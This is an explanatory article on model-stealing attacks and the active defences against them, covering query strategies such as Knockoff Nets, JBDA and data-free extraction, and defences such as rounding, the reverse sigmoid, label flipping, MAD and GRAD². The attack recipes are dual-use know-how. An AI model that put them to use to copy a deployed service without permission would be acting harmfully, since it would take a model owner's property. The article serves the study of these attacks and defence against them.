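# Active defences against model stealing and the assumptions they depend on

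## What model stealing is and what an active defence does

Model stealing, or model extraction, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the answers it gives to queries, without access to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The target is usually a model that a company keeps on its own servers and whose predictions it sells by the query. Researchers call the target the victim and the attacker's model the copy, though many papers call the copy a substitute, clone or student. An active defence changes, withholds or prices the victim's answers so that a copy trained on them is worse or costs more.

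Research on model stealing goes back to 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that a moderate number of queries was enough to copy linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 target image classifiers, so much of the evidence on attack and defence comes from small images. The commercial stakes are now largely in language models, which were the targets of the 2026 distillation campaigns.

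### How an attacker makes a copy

Suppose a service sorts pictures into cats, foxes and dogs. The attacker sends a picture, and the victim returns cat 0.70, fox 0.20, dog 0.10. The full list of probabilities goes by the name of soft labels; the name of the top class alone, "cat", is the hard label. The attacker stores the picture together with the answer, does the same with thousands of other pictures, and then trains a network of its own on the stored pairs. For this picture, training tries to lower the cross-entropy

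$$-\big(0.70\,\log c_{\text{cat}} + 0.20\,\log c_{\text{fox}} + 0.10\,\log c_{\text{dog}}\big),$$

where the $c$'s are the copy's own probabilities. The sum is smallest when the copy also gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Had the service returned only "cat", the loss would shrink to $-\log c_{\text{cat}}$, which pushes the copy towards complete certainty and carries no hint that the animal looks more like a fox than a dog. That hint helps the thief. It also helps an honest customer who wants to know how far to trust the answer, and most of the trouble with active defences starts here.

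Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies commonly and lawfully use it to compress their own large models into cheaper ones. It is also the usual way to steal a language model. The attacker sends prompts to the model and trains another model on the replies. Some language models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and an attacker who can see the trace can train on that too.

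What the attacker wants is a copy $C$ that behaves like the victim $V$ on the inputs the victim was built for. With $D_V$ for the distribution of those inputs and $L$ for a measure of disagreement such as the cross-entropy above, the objective is

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_V}\big[\,L(V(x),\, C(x))\,\big].$$

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the attacker's objective as a sum over the victim's test set. The attacker rarely has that data, so they minimise the same objective over queries from another source, $D_A$. Inputs that resemble the victim's training data are called in-distribution, and those that do not are called out-of-distribution.

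A mismatch between $D_A$ and $D_V$ can make the attacker's copy much less accurate, but the size of the effect depends on the task. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The victim classified 95.5% of test pictures correctly. A copy reached 93.5% when the queries came from CIFAR-100, a sister collection from the same source. The best copy reached 66.6% when the queries were photographs of house numbers, and 37.2% when they were handwritten digits. But when the victim's task was to read house numbers, even queries of pure random noise produced a copy with more than 84% accuracy.

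### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two different ways, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave the distinction its standard form. Accuracy is the probability that the copy is right, and fidelity is the probability that it agrees with the victim:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\hat{C}(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat{C}(x) = \hat{V}(x)\big],$$

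where $\hat{C}(x)$ and $\hat{V}(x)$ are the top classes and $y$ is the truth. If the animal in the example is really a fox, the victim has made a mistake. An accurate copy answers "fox", a faithful one "cat".

Whether an attacker needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. A competitor who wants a product to sell needs accuracy and has no use for the victim's errors. Someone who plans a further attack needs fidelity, because they can use the copy to search for adversarial examples before trying them on the real service. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a model err. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds that a successful copy also makes it possible to recover private training data.

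Fidelity is the harder goal. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a victim that classifies pictures of clothing, and gave the attacker the victim's exact training set and random seeds. The copy agreed with the victim on 93.7% of test pictures but only 65.7% of random inputs, because small random differences in computation are enough to make two training runs diverge. To get a closer match, they computed the victim's weights directly instead of training a copy. This method worked for networks with a single hidden layer and needed the victim's raw outputs at very high numerical precision. Active defences mostly face attackers who train a copy on the victim's answers and can tolerate a few disagreements.

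### Where the queries come from

Attacks differ most in how the attacker finds inputs to send. Three families recur in almost every test of a defence.

The simplest attacker queries the victim with downloaded public pictures. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) built four victims, including a classifier of 200 bird species and one that grades eye disease from retinal scans. They queried each with 60,000 pictures drawn at random from large public collections, recorded the probabilities and used them to train a copy that started from a public pre-trained network. The copies reached 81% to 96% of their victims' accuracy. Only about 1% of the bird species had a matching category in ImageNet, one of the public collections, yet the bird copy scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%. It seems the pictures need not show birds, as long as they are varied enough for the victim's probabilities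 to reveal how it distinguishes patterns.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing pictures adaptively, rewarding queries when the victim was confident, the classes were diverse or the copy was still wrong. This raised the bird copy to 69.7%. On the retinal scans, it did worse than choosing ImageNet pictures at random, because that victim was confident about everything and so the reward carried little information. Against a commercial service that recognises facial attributes, $30 of queries produced a copy with 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's performance. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the attack as one of its two test attacks.

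An attacker with a handful of real examples can multiply them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, called their recipe Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, and later papers shorten it to JBDA. The attacker labels a small seed set $S_0$ by querying the victim, trains a first copy, and asks of each picture how the copy's score for the victim's label would change with each pixel. (The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities; the attacker computes it on the copy because the victim's internals are out of reach.) Every pixel then moves a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the score, and the altered pictures join the set:

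$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\,x + \lambda\cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(J_C[\hat{V}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\} \cup S_\rho .$$

The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only hard labels and was 94.97% accurate. Their copy reached 67.00% accuracy when they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, and 81.20% when they started from 150 digits in a standard test set. Both copies were much less accurate than the original, but the aim was to craft adversarial examples, and 84.24% of those crafted on the better copy fooled the service. *D-ADD* (2025) also attributes the low accuracy of JBDA copies to the method's aim, which is to trace the victim's decision boundaries (the borders between its classes) rather than to match its accuracy. Defenders still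 have reason to test against JBDA, because its queries are slightly altered real examples and look far more like ordinary traffic than random public pictures do.

The third kind of attacker has no pictures at all and makes them. In the data-free method of Truong and colleagues, a second network, the generator $G$, turns random noise $z$ into images. The generator learns to produce images on which victim and copy disagree, while the copy learns to remove the disagreement:

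$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,L\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\,\big].$$

To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the victim's answer changes when the image changes. Without the victim's weights, the attacker has to alter the image slightly and query the victim again, which multiplies the number of queries. The copy of the house-number reader reached 0.99 of the victim's accuracy after 2 million queries, and the CIFAR-10 copy reached 0.92 after 20 million. Orekondy and colleagues quoted a price of $1 to $2 per thousand queries for image services in 2018. At that price, the CIFAR-10 attack would cost $20,000 to $40,000, compared with $60 to $120 for one of their own attacks. Later work relaxed the requirements. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) used only hard labels, meaning the victim's predicted class without probabilities.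 *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also used only hard labels, and sent the victim a fixed number of images from a modern image generator in a single pass.

### What makes a defence active

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts protective measures into those that detect attacks, those that verify ownership, those that prevent extraction, and combinations of these. Active defences are the ones that prevent extraction. Given the picture from the example, an active defence might change the answer to cat 0.60, fox 0.10, dog 0.30, return only "cat" without the numbers, or refuse to answer. It might also charge money for the answer or require the customer's machine to solve a computing puzzle first.

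The defender must limit how much it alters answers, or the service becomes useless to honest users. This limit, called the utility budget, is the largest change the defender allows to an answer. Papers often measure the change by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities. The altered answer above changes cat by 0.10, fox by 0.10 and dog by 0.20, so it uses 0.40 out of a possible 2. "Cat" is still the top class, so a customer who reads only the top class is unaffected, but one who relies on the probabilities gets bad data. The copier learns that the animal looks more like a dog than a fox.

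Detection on its own only raises an alarm. It can become part of an active defence, as in SAME, where Xie and colleagues compute a suspicion score for every query and let the defender refuse high-scoring queries or require harder puzzles for them. Watermarks help only after the model has been copied. The owner makes the model give unusual answers to certain secret inputs, hopes that a copy will give them too, and uses those answers as evidence in a dispute. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and they conclude that owners have no legal means of protecting them after a leak. If they are right, proof of theft is less useful to the owner, and the case for making theft harder is stronger.

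### What the defences assume

No active defence works against every conceivable copier. Each relies on beliefs about what the defender has and what the attacker does, and published results hold only as far as those beliefs do. Xie and colleagues designed SAME to escape several demands that earlier defences place on the defender. With one addition, the stand-in model, the demands are these:

- The defender has outlier reference data: out-of-distribution examples, collected in advance, that stand for an attacker's queries. It can use them to train a model to give flat answers to strange inputs, a third each for cat, fox and dog. Xie and colleagues warn that a detector built this way does badly when the real attack looks very different from the reference data.
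- The defender can open or retrain the model. Some methods need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and gradients beyond the answers. Others add a second objective to the victim's training, which costs computing time and can lower accuracy on the original task.
- The defender keeps query histories. PRADA, a detector from 2019, logs each user's queries and looks for suspicious patterns across them.
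- The defender has a good stand-in model. To pick the answer that will mislead a copy most, it has to predict how the answer will change a network it cannot see. So it trains an imitation of the attacker's copy (papers call it a surrogate or proxy student) and calculates on that. If the real copy learns differently, the calculation may be off.

The beliefs about the attacker are easier to overlook, because standard test attacks tend to satisfy them.

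- The attacker sends unfamiliar queries. This is true of someone who shows ImageNet pictures to a bird classifier. It was false of the attacker in another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, who held the victim's CIFAR-10 training pictures without their labels. By learning from the unlabelled pictures as well, that attacker needed 250 queries for a copy with 87.98% accuracy, against the victim's 95.75%. Holding the very same pictures is an extreme case. Still, Oliynyk and colleagues think that data from the victim's own field may be the most practical scenario for image classifiers, and they found it the least developed in the literature.
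- The attacker needs probabilities. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) spells this out for Knockoff Nets: the service always returns the complete list. Yet the MetaMind attack of 2016 had already run on hard labels.
- The attacker believes what it receives, and trains on the answers exactly as they arrive. An adaptive attacker, who knows or suspects the defence and changes method to suit, may try to repair the answers first or throw the doubtful ones away.
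- The attacker uses one account. Histories, quotas and rising prices all work per customer, and an attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts looks like many small customers. Xie and colleagues raise this against PRADA, and for language models *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* takes copying through multiple accounts as the threat to defend against.

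## 2016–2019: Returning less detail and adding noise

The first defences answered an attack that treated the victim's probabilities as equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the total into a probability. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, weights $w$ and constant $b$,

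$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+b .$$

The attacker chose $x$ and the service returned $p$, so each query gave a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns. The attacker could solve for all of them with $d+1$ suitable queries. On the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copy gave the same label as the victim's model on every input they tried. The attack would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform.

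Neural networks are harder to solve with algebra, but an attacker can still fit the equations numerically. Copying networks with one hidden layer of 20 units to more than 99.9% agreement took 5,410 queries on average. Decision trees required a different method. A tree sorts inputs into final groups, called leaves, and reports the same confidence for every input in a leaf, so a confidence with many digits can identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time and checks whether the confidence changes. Tramèr and colleagues also ran their attacks online against Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon, which returned 16 significant digits, took 650 queries and cost seven cents.

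### Rounding and label-only answers

The obvious defence against an attack that depends on exact numbers is to return less exact ones. Suppose the victim's full answer for the picture in the running example is cat 0.7013, fox 0.1962, dog 0.1025. Rounding to two decimals gives the 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 used earlier. For a model that only separates cats from everything else, rounding would change the left side of the equation from 0.8535 to 0.8473, and the attacker would recover slightly wrong weights. The error is greater when the victim is nearly certain. For example, 0.9996 rounds to 1.00, which makes the left side infinite.

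Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, though it still did far better than one that used labels alone. Attacks on decision trees were more sensitive to rounding. For some trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack because different leaves began to have the same score, which the attack used to tell them apart.

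The stricter measure is to return only the label, "cat". The attacker then can't write down an equation from a single answer, but can search for the place where the label changes. Starting from one input that gets "cat" and another that does not, they query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label switches, and repeat. The search closes in on a point on the boundary, where $w\cdot x+b\approx 0$. This gives the attacker an equation again, but it takes many queries instead of one. Lowd and Meek published this method in 2005, and it works only for linear two-class models. For the other models, Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy on the labels.

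| Victim | Average queries with probabilities | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 2,050 |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The network copied from labels was also slightly worse, with 99.16% agreement on test data. Even with a fifty- or hundredfold increase in queries, the label-only attacks would have cost only about $1, $13 and $54 at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries.

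These were small models, and the attacker wanted a near-perfect match. Orekondy and colleagues tested the same measures against Knockoff Nets, their attack with public pictures. Their victim model sorted pictures into 256 classes of object with 78.8% accuracy, and a copy trained on its full probabilities for ImageNet pictures reached 75.4%. Rounding to two decimals left the copy with 0.99 of that accuracy, or roughly 75%. When the service kept only the five highest probabilities and set the rest to zero, the copy kept 0.96 (about 72%), and with the top two (cat 0.7013, fox 0.1962, dog 0) it kept 0.91 (about 69%). Only returning the bare label lowered the copy's accuracy much, to between 0.76 and 0.84 of the full-probability result (about 57% to 63%).

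Rounding fails here because training does not need exact numbers. Rounded probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 still indicate that the animal looks more like a fox than a dog, and most of that information remains when only two classes are listed. Such information greatly helps a copy learn. In another of their results, a copy trained on the probabilities the victim gave for its own training pictures scored 82.6%, better than the victim.

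### The reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, went on returning probabilities but made them misleading. They asked which change to an answer would most increase the loss of a copy that already matched the victim. The solution was to push the top class down and the others up as far as possible, and they softened it so that the numbers kept some meaning. Write $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the sigmoid function and $s^{-1}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for its inverse. A true probability $p_j$ then becomes the served value

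$$\tilde p_j = \alpha\Big(p_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_j)) - \tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

The inner bracket is positive when $p_j$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so large probabilities shrink and small ones grow. The defender sets the size of the change with $\beta$ and its shape with $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ rescales the list to sum to 1. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.64$, the running example becomes cat 0.63, fox 0.31, dog 0.26 before rescaling, and the customer receives about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.22. "Cat" still ranks first, and the total change is 0.34 out of a possible 2.

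An attacker who knows the formula may be unable to invert it, because different true probabilities can produce the same value. If the dog's true probability had been 0.02 instead of 0.10, its value before rescaling would also have been 0.26. The curve starts at 0.32 for a true probability of zero, dips to about 0.25 and climbs again, so most values in the dip correspond to two true probabilities. A mirror-image hump near 1 creates the same ambiguity for high probabilities. With $K$ classes, a single answer could have come from up to $2^K$ candidate lists of probabilities. The dip can also reverse the order of the losing classes. At these settings, an animal with a true probability of zero gets 0.32, more than the fox.

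Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and one of film reviews. Their attacker knew the victim's architecture, held unlabelled examples from the same source as the victim's training data, and sent 19,200 queries. The copy's agreement with the victim fell from 0.82 to 0.40 on CIFAR-10, from 0.93 to 0.68 on handwritten digits, and from an already low 0.48 to 0.02 on CIFAR-100. Random noise that preserved the ranking of the classes was less consistent. It cut agreement to 0.46 on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on pictures of clothing.

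The defence lowered the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 75% to 73%, but it changed the top class for 15% of the test pictures, which can happen when no class dominates. The formula protects confident victims best, because it changes their answers most. The copy of a CIFAR-10 victim with 75% accuracy was 37 points less accurate than the victim, whereas the gap was one point for a victim with 24% accuracy.

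In the next tests, the attacker knew about the defence. Building the same formula into the copy gave an agreement of 0.10. A small network trained on 16,670 pairs of true and served answers recovered some of the lost information, but the resulting copy reached only 0.22, though trained reversal did much better in later work. Discarding the probabilities and keeping only the top class gave 0.78, almost as high as without any defence.

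Lee and colleagues had expected this, since their stated aim was to force the attacker back to labels. They measured the defence by how many more queries the attacker would then need for the same agreement, which was four times as many on CIFAR-10 and about 64 times as many on handwritten digits. At the $1 to $10 per thousand queries they quote for image services, the CIFAR-10 attacker's bill would rise from $5–$48 to $19–$192. The reverse sigmoid therefore protects the owner about as well as returning the label alone when the attacker ignores the returned probabilities. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) builds on its noise function because it needs no second model to generate the noise.

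### Random label flipping

An attacker can copy a model from its labels alone, so a defender may consider falsifying them. The simplest scheme is to return a wrong label with a fixed probability $\rho$, whatever the input. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, showed that an attacker can defeat this scheme by sending the same input many times and taking the majority answer. If a two-class service returns the wrong label 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is correct with a probability of about 98%.

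They also put a bound on the cost. Suppose an attack needs $q$ queries against truthful answers and fails with probability at most $\delta$. Against random flips, a version with repetition needs

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries and fails with probability at most $2\delta$. The fraction is 12.5 when $\rho=0.1$ and 200 when $\rho=0.4$. It becomes infinite only at $\rho=0.5$, where a two-class service is a coin toss. With more classes the defender may not be safe even there. If the service answers "cat" 40% of the time and "fox" and "dog" 30% each, it is wrong more often than right, and the most frequent answer is still "cat".

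Learning algorithms designed for noisy labels do better than the bound. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear two-class model with 64 features using 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price, when all the labels were correct. With 40% of the labels flipped, reaching the same precision took 36,546 queries and $3.65. At that noise level, an honest customer who submits each input once would get wrong answers 40% of the time. A service could stop attackers from repeating a query and taking the majority answer by always returning the same label for the same input, but an attacker can also average over different inputs.

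A subtler scheme concentrates the noise near the boundary between classes, where it most hinders copying. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had proposed a service that holds a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. Far from the boundary the classifiers agree, so most customers notice nothing, but close to it they disagree and the answer is nearly random. Active learners, which choose their own queries, concentrate on this region because truthful answers there are the most informative. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the probability that an answer was flipped at the points such a learner chose. It averaged close to one half, sometimes above and sometimes below. Taking the majority of repeated answers is then useless, since the attacker cannot know where the majority is wrong. The best active learners the researchers tried failed to recover the model.

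A much cruder learner succeeded. It draws inputs $x_i$ at random from all directions, records each label $y_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

$$v=\sum_i y_i\,x_i, \qquad \hat w = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The sum mostly adds inputs on the positive side of the boundary and mostly subtracts those on the negative side. Both push $v$ towards the true weights, while the components perpendicular to those weights cancel, along with much of the noise. Estimating the weights to within about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, or $1. Reducing the error to 0.001 took about ten million queries, or $1,000, whereas extracting the undefended model's weights to within 0.0001 had cost nine cents.

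Input-dependent noise therefore made a precise copy harder to make, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues still considered it the most promising direction. They also concluded that a service might have to give up accuracy to prevent copying. Their evidence on these noise schemes comes from linear models with two classes, and they left deep networks to future work.

### What the attacker needs and what customers lose

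Rounding, truncation and the reverse sigmoid all assume that the attacker needs the probabilities and trusts them. An attacker who keeps only the top class avoids all three defences, but needs more queries and loses some accuracy. Label flipping works even if the attacker doesn't need the probabilities, but only if the attacker trusts each label. The standard setting in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* is still an attacker who trusts the model's outputs.

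Honest customers have more trouble doing without confidence scores. A customer who has a person check every picture scored below 0.60 would accept the cat at 0.70. If the service returns only "cat", the customer cannot apply this rule. If the service uses the reverse sigmoid, it returns 0.53, and the customer has an answer checked that they would otherwise have accepted. Tramèr and colleagues considered rounding because they accepted that some applications need confidence scores. Lee and colleagues justified their defence partly by arguing that removing probabilities makes a service much less useful.

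Their own measurements weaken that case. They compared the probabilities customers received with the model's true ones by cosine similarity, on which identical lists score 1, and the average for handwritten digits was 0.41. Ten equal probabilities would score 0.32 against a fully confident answer, so those customers were getting close to equal probabilities for all ten digits. A bare label might have served them better, because it would have kept them from setting thresholds on misleading probabilities.

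## 2019–2022: Choosing the answer that misleads a copier most

The reverse sigmoid distorts every answer by the same formula, regardless of what a copy would learn from it. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who had published the Knockoff Nets attack a year earlier, considered how the copy is trained. They looked for the answer that would harm a copy most while staying acceptably close to the true one.

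A neural network learns in small steps. After each picture, training moves the copy's weights $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the victim returns the probabilities $y_1,\dots,y_K$ and the copy currently gives $c_1,\dots,c_K$, the cross-entropy makes this update direction

$$u=-\nabla_w L=\sum_{k} y_k\,\nabla_w\log c_k = G^{\top}y .$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the change in weights that would raise the copy's log-probability for class $k$ fastest. The copy's update is a mixture of these rows in proportions set by the victim's answer, so the defender changes the update by changing the answer.

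The defence serves the answer $\tilde y$ whose update points furthest away from the true one. With $\theta$ for the angle between the two updates, it looks for

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\lVert \frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\top}\tilde y\rVert}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\lVert G^{\top}y\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = \max_{\tilde y}\;2\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

under two constraints. The served numbers must be valid probabilities, and their total change $\sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|$ must stay within the utility budget $\varepsilon$. Orekondy and colleagues call the method MAD, for maximizing angular deviation. A variant, MAD-argmax, also requires the top class to stay the same, so the service is exactly as accurate as before.

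### A worked example

The true answer for the picture is cat 0.70, fox 0.20, dog 0.10, and a copy that has learned nothing yet gives each class one third. A real network computes one score per class from millions of weights, then turns the scores into probabilities. This example keeps the arithmetic small by having the copy learn its three scores directly. The update direction is then the served answer minus one third for each class.

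The true answer gives the update (0.37, −0.13, −0.23), which raises the score for cat and lowers the other two. Now suppose the service returns (0.41, 0.20, 0.39). "Cat" still comes first, but the update is (0.08, −0.13, 0.06), which raises dog almost as much as cat. The angle between the two updates follows from

$$\cos\theta=\frac{0.0327}{0.455\times 0.164}\approx 0.44,\qquad \theta\approx 64^\circ ,$$

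where the numerator is the inner product of the two updates and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Other answers turn the same copy by very different amounts:

| Answer served (cat, fox, dog) | Total change | Turn of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.26, 0.22 (reverse sigmoid) | 0.34 | 2° |
| 1, 0, 0 (label only) | 0.60 | 9° |
| 0.41, 0.20, 0.39 | 0.58 | 64° |
| 0, 0.45, 0.55 | 1.40 | 179° |

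The size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its effect. The reverse sigmoid roughly halves the length of this copy's update but barely changes its direction. The bare label and the 64-degree answer differ from the truth by nearly the same amount, but only the 64-degree answer misleads the copy.

Keeping "cat" as the top answer also limits the damage. Any answer that ranks cat first produces an update within 60 degrees of the one produced by the label alone, which is itself 9 degrees from the true update, so no such answer can turn this copy's update by more than 69 degrees. To push the copy backwards, the service has to rank another class first.

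### How MAD finds its answer

The objective is hard to maximise, and standard step-by-step methods often ended in poor solutions. As a shortcut, Orekondy and colleagues try each of the $K$ answers that give one class full probability, pick the one that changes the direction of the copier's update most, and move from the true answer towards it until the budget runs out. For MAD-argmax, they try the extreme answers that keep the right class first or tied for first, such as an even split between cat and dog.

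In the example, the winning answer is complete certainty in "dog", which would turn the update by 129 degrees. Moving towards it by a total change of 0.58 gives (0.47, 0.14, 0.39) and a turn of 55 degrees. That is less than the 64 degrees possible with the same budget, because the shortcut also uses some of it to lower fox.

All this requires $G$, which belongs to a network the defender can't see. Orekondy and colleagues calculated it on an untrained stand-in network with random weights.

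"Prediction Poisoning" tested MAD on six image classifiers, covering handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 200 bird species and 256 classes of object, and gave each attacker 50,000 queries. Knockoff Nets was the strongest attack. When the victim was undefended, its copies ranged from 51.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 99.1% on digits. With MAD, the digit copy fell to 69.8% and the victim lost less than one point of its own accuracy. The bird copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the victim lost two points. On digits, the copy made by a later variant of the JBDA attack fell from 87.3% to 35.7%. Random noise strong enough to push a copy below 70% lowered the victim's accuracy by tens of points.

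These results required large budgets. Bringing the digit copy below 80% took a total change of 0.95, while the reverse sigmoid needed about 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the workable budgets lay between 0.95 and 0.99. They stop just short of 1 because a fully confident answer has to lose half its probability before another class can overtake it, and moving that half elsewhere is a total change of exactly 1. Below 1, confident labels survive, but a customer who reads the probabilities may receive little more than 0.50 where the victim computed 1.00.

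A deep network's updates are also harder to turn than those of the three-score copy. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a defence that knew the copy's exact weights used a budget of about 1 to turn the update by 25 degrees on average. At that angle the copy still improves, but more slowly. Turning the update past 90 degrees, where the copy's loss on test pictures rose, required the full budget of 2, which lets the service return any answer. With that budget, the average turn was 115 degrees when the defence used the copy's real weights and 77 degrees when it used the stand-in.

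### Gradient redirection

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with something easier to maximise. The defender picks a target direction $z$ in the space of the copy's weights and pushes the update as far that way as the budget allows:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\langle G^{\top}\tilde y,\,z\rangle=\max_{\tilde y}\;\sum_k \tilde y_k\,v_k,\qquad v=Gz ,$$

with the same constraints on probabilities and total change. The objective is now linear. Each class has a fixed value $v_k$, the amount of push that a unit of probability on that class buys, and the best answer follows from sorting the classes by value. The defender adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the most valuable class, or as much as fits before it reaches 1, and takes the same amount from the least valuable. If that class runs out, the next least valuable supplies the rest. Mazeika and colleagues prove that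 no permitted answer does better, and the time needed grows only as $K\log K$.

In the running example, let $z$ point directly against the true update. The values are then −0.37 for cat, 0.13 for fox and 0.23 for dog. With a budget of 0.58, the procedure moves 0.29 from cat to dog and leaves fox unchanged, which gives the 64-degree answer (0.41, 0.20, 0.39). On real networks too, the procedure turned the update further than MAD did, even though MAD optimizes for that angle and the procedure doesn't.

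A different weakness appears when the copy learns from many pictures at once. Suppose a second picture has the true answer cat 0.10, fox 0.20, dog 0.70. Pushing against its true update moves 0.29 from dog to cat, the opposite of the change to the first picture. The two falsifications cancel for any weights that the two pictures affect alike. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used the same $z$, a vector of ones, for every query, which pushes every weight of the copy upwards. The only merits of this direction are that it is constant and doesn't help the copier, but it produced a substantially stronger defence than pushing against each true update separately. They named the full method GRAD².

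The victim models classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200 bird species. The experiments focused on attackers with relevant pictures, who used between 30,000 and about 184,000 ImageNet photographs from categories that overlapped with the victim's. The table gives the copies' accuracy when the defence made an average total change of 0.5 to the answers, and when it lowered the victim's own accuracy by one point.

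| Victim and its accuracy | No defence | MAD, change of 0.5 | GRAD², change of 0.5 | MAD, one point | GRAD², one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94.0% | 91.0% | 90.5% | 84.5% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 75.0% | 64.5% | 57.4% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Birds, 81.4% | 59.7% | 48.3% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 45.9% |

GRAD² is better than MAD in every row, but a copy that is 84.5% accurate may still be worth having. At a change of 0.1, which a customer might not mind, GRAD² lowered the copies' accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. The bird results also cast doubt on how much the gradients contribute. Moving probability to a random wrong class, by the same average amount of 0.5, reduced the bird copy's accuracy to 49.3%, only one point higher than with MAD. Orekondy and colleagues had found a clearer benefit on digits, where MAD beat both random targets and a version that ignored the copy's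 gradients.

The defender can also choose $z$ to plant a watermark in the copy. Mazeika and colleagues set $z$ to the direction that would teach the copy a particular answer to one secret picture. The copies learned that answer even though the attacker never sent the picture. But for this demonstration, they gave the defender white-box access to the copy throughout its training.

### How closely the stand-in must match

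The two teams disagree about which stand-in has gradients closest to the real copy's.

Orekondy and colleagues tried stand-ins for the copier's network at several stages of training, and the untrained one gave the best defence. They guessed that this was because a network with a high loss gives stronger gradient signals. Mazeika and colleagues measured how far answers designed on a stand-in pushed the real copy in the intended direction, and found that answers designed on untrained stand-ins transferred very poorly. They trained their own stand-in on the attacker's queries, labelled with the victim's answers, and stopped after 10 of the usual 50 passes through the data. They suspect that the earlier team's trained stand-ins did worse than the untrained one because those stand-ins were trained on the victim's training pictures.

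This makes GRAD² stronger and harder to deploy. The experiments assume that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch before training begins, so the defender can study the whole batch before answering any of it. A live service has to answer the first query before it sees the second. It would need to keep retraining the stand-in as queries arrive and identify which ones are the attacker's, though Mazeika and colleagues write that the defender may not know an attack is under way. MAD requires much less because it treats each query separately, with a fixed stand-in and no history, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over several accounts.

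The defences still worked when the defender's stand-in had a different architecture from the attacker's copy. Orekondy and colleagues used VGG-16 as the stand-in, and their defence held up against copies with other architectures, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet. Mazeika and colleagues used a Wide ResNet as the stand-in against a VGG-16 copy, and their defence lost almost no strength. All of these models are image classifiers trained in much the same way.

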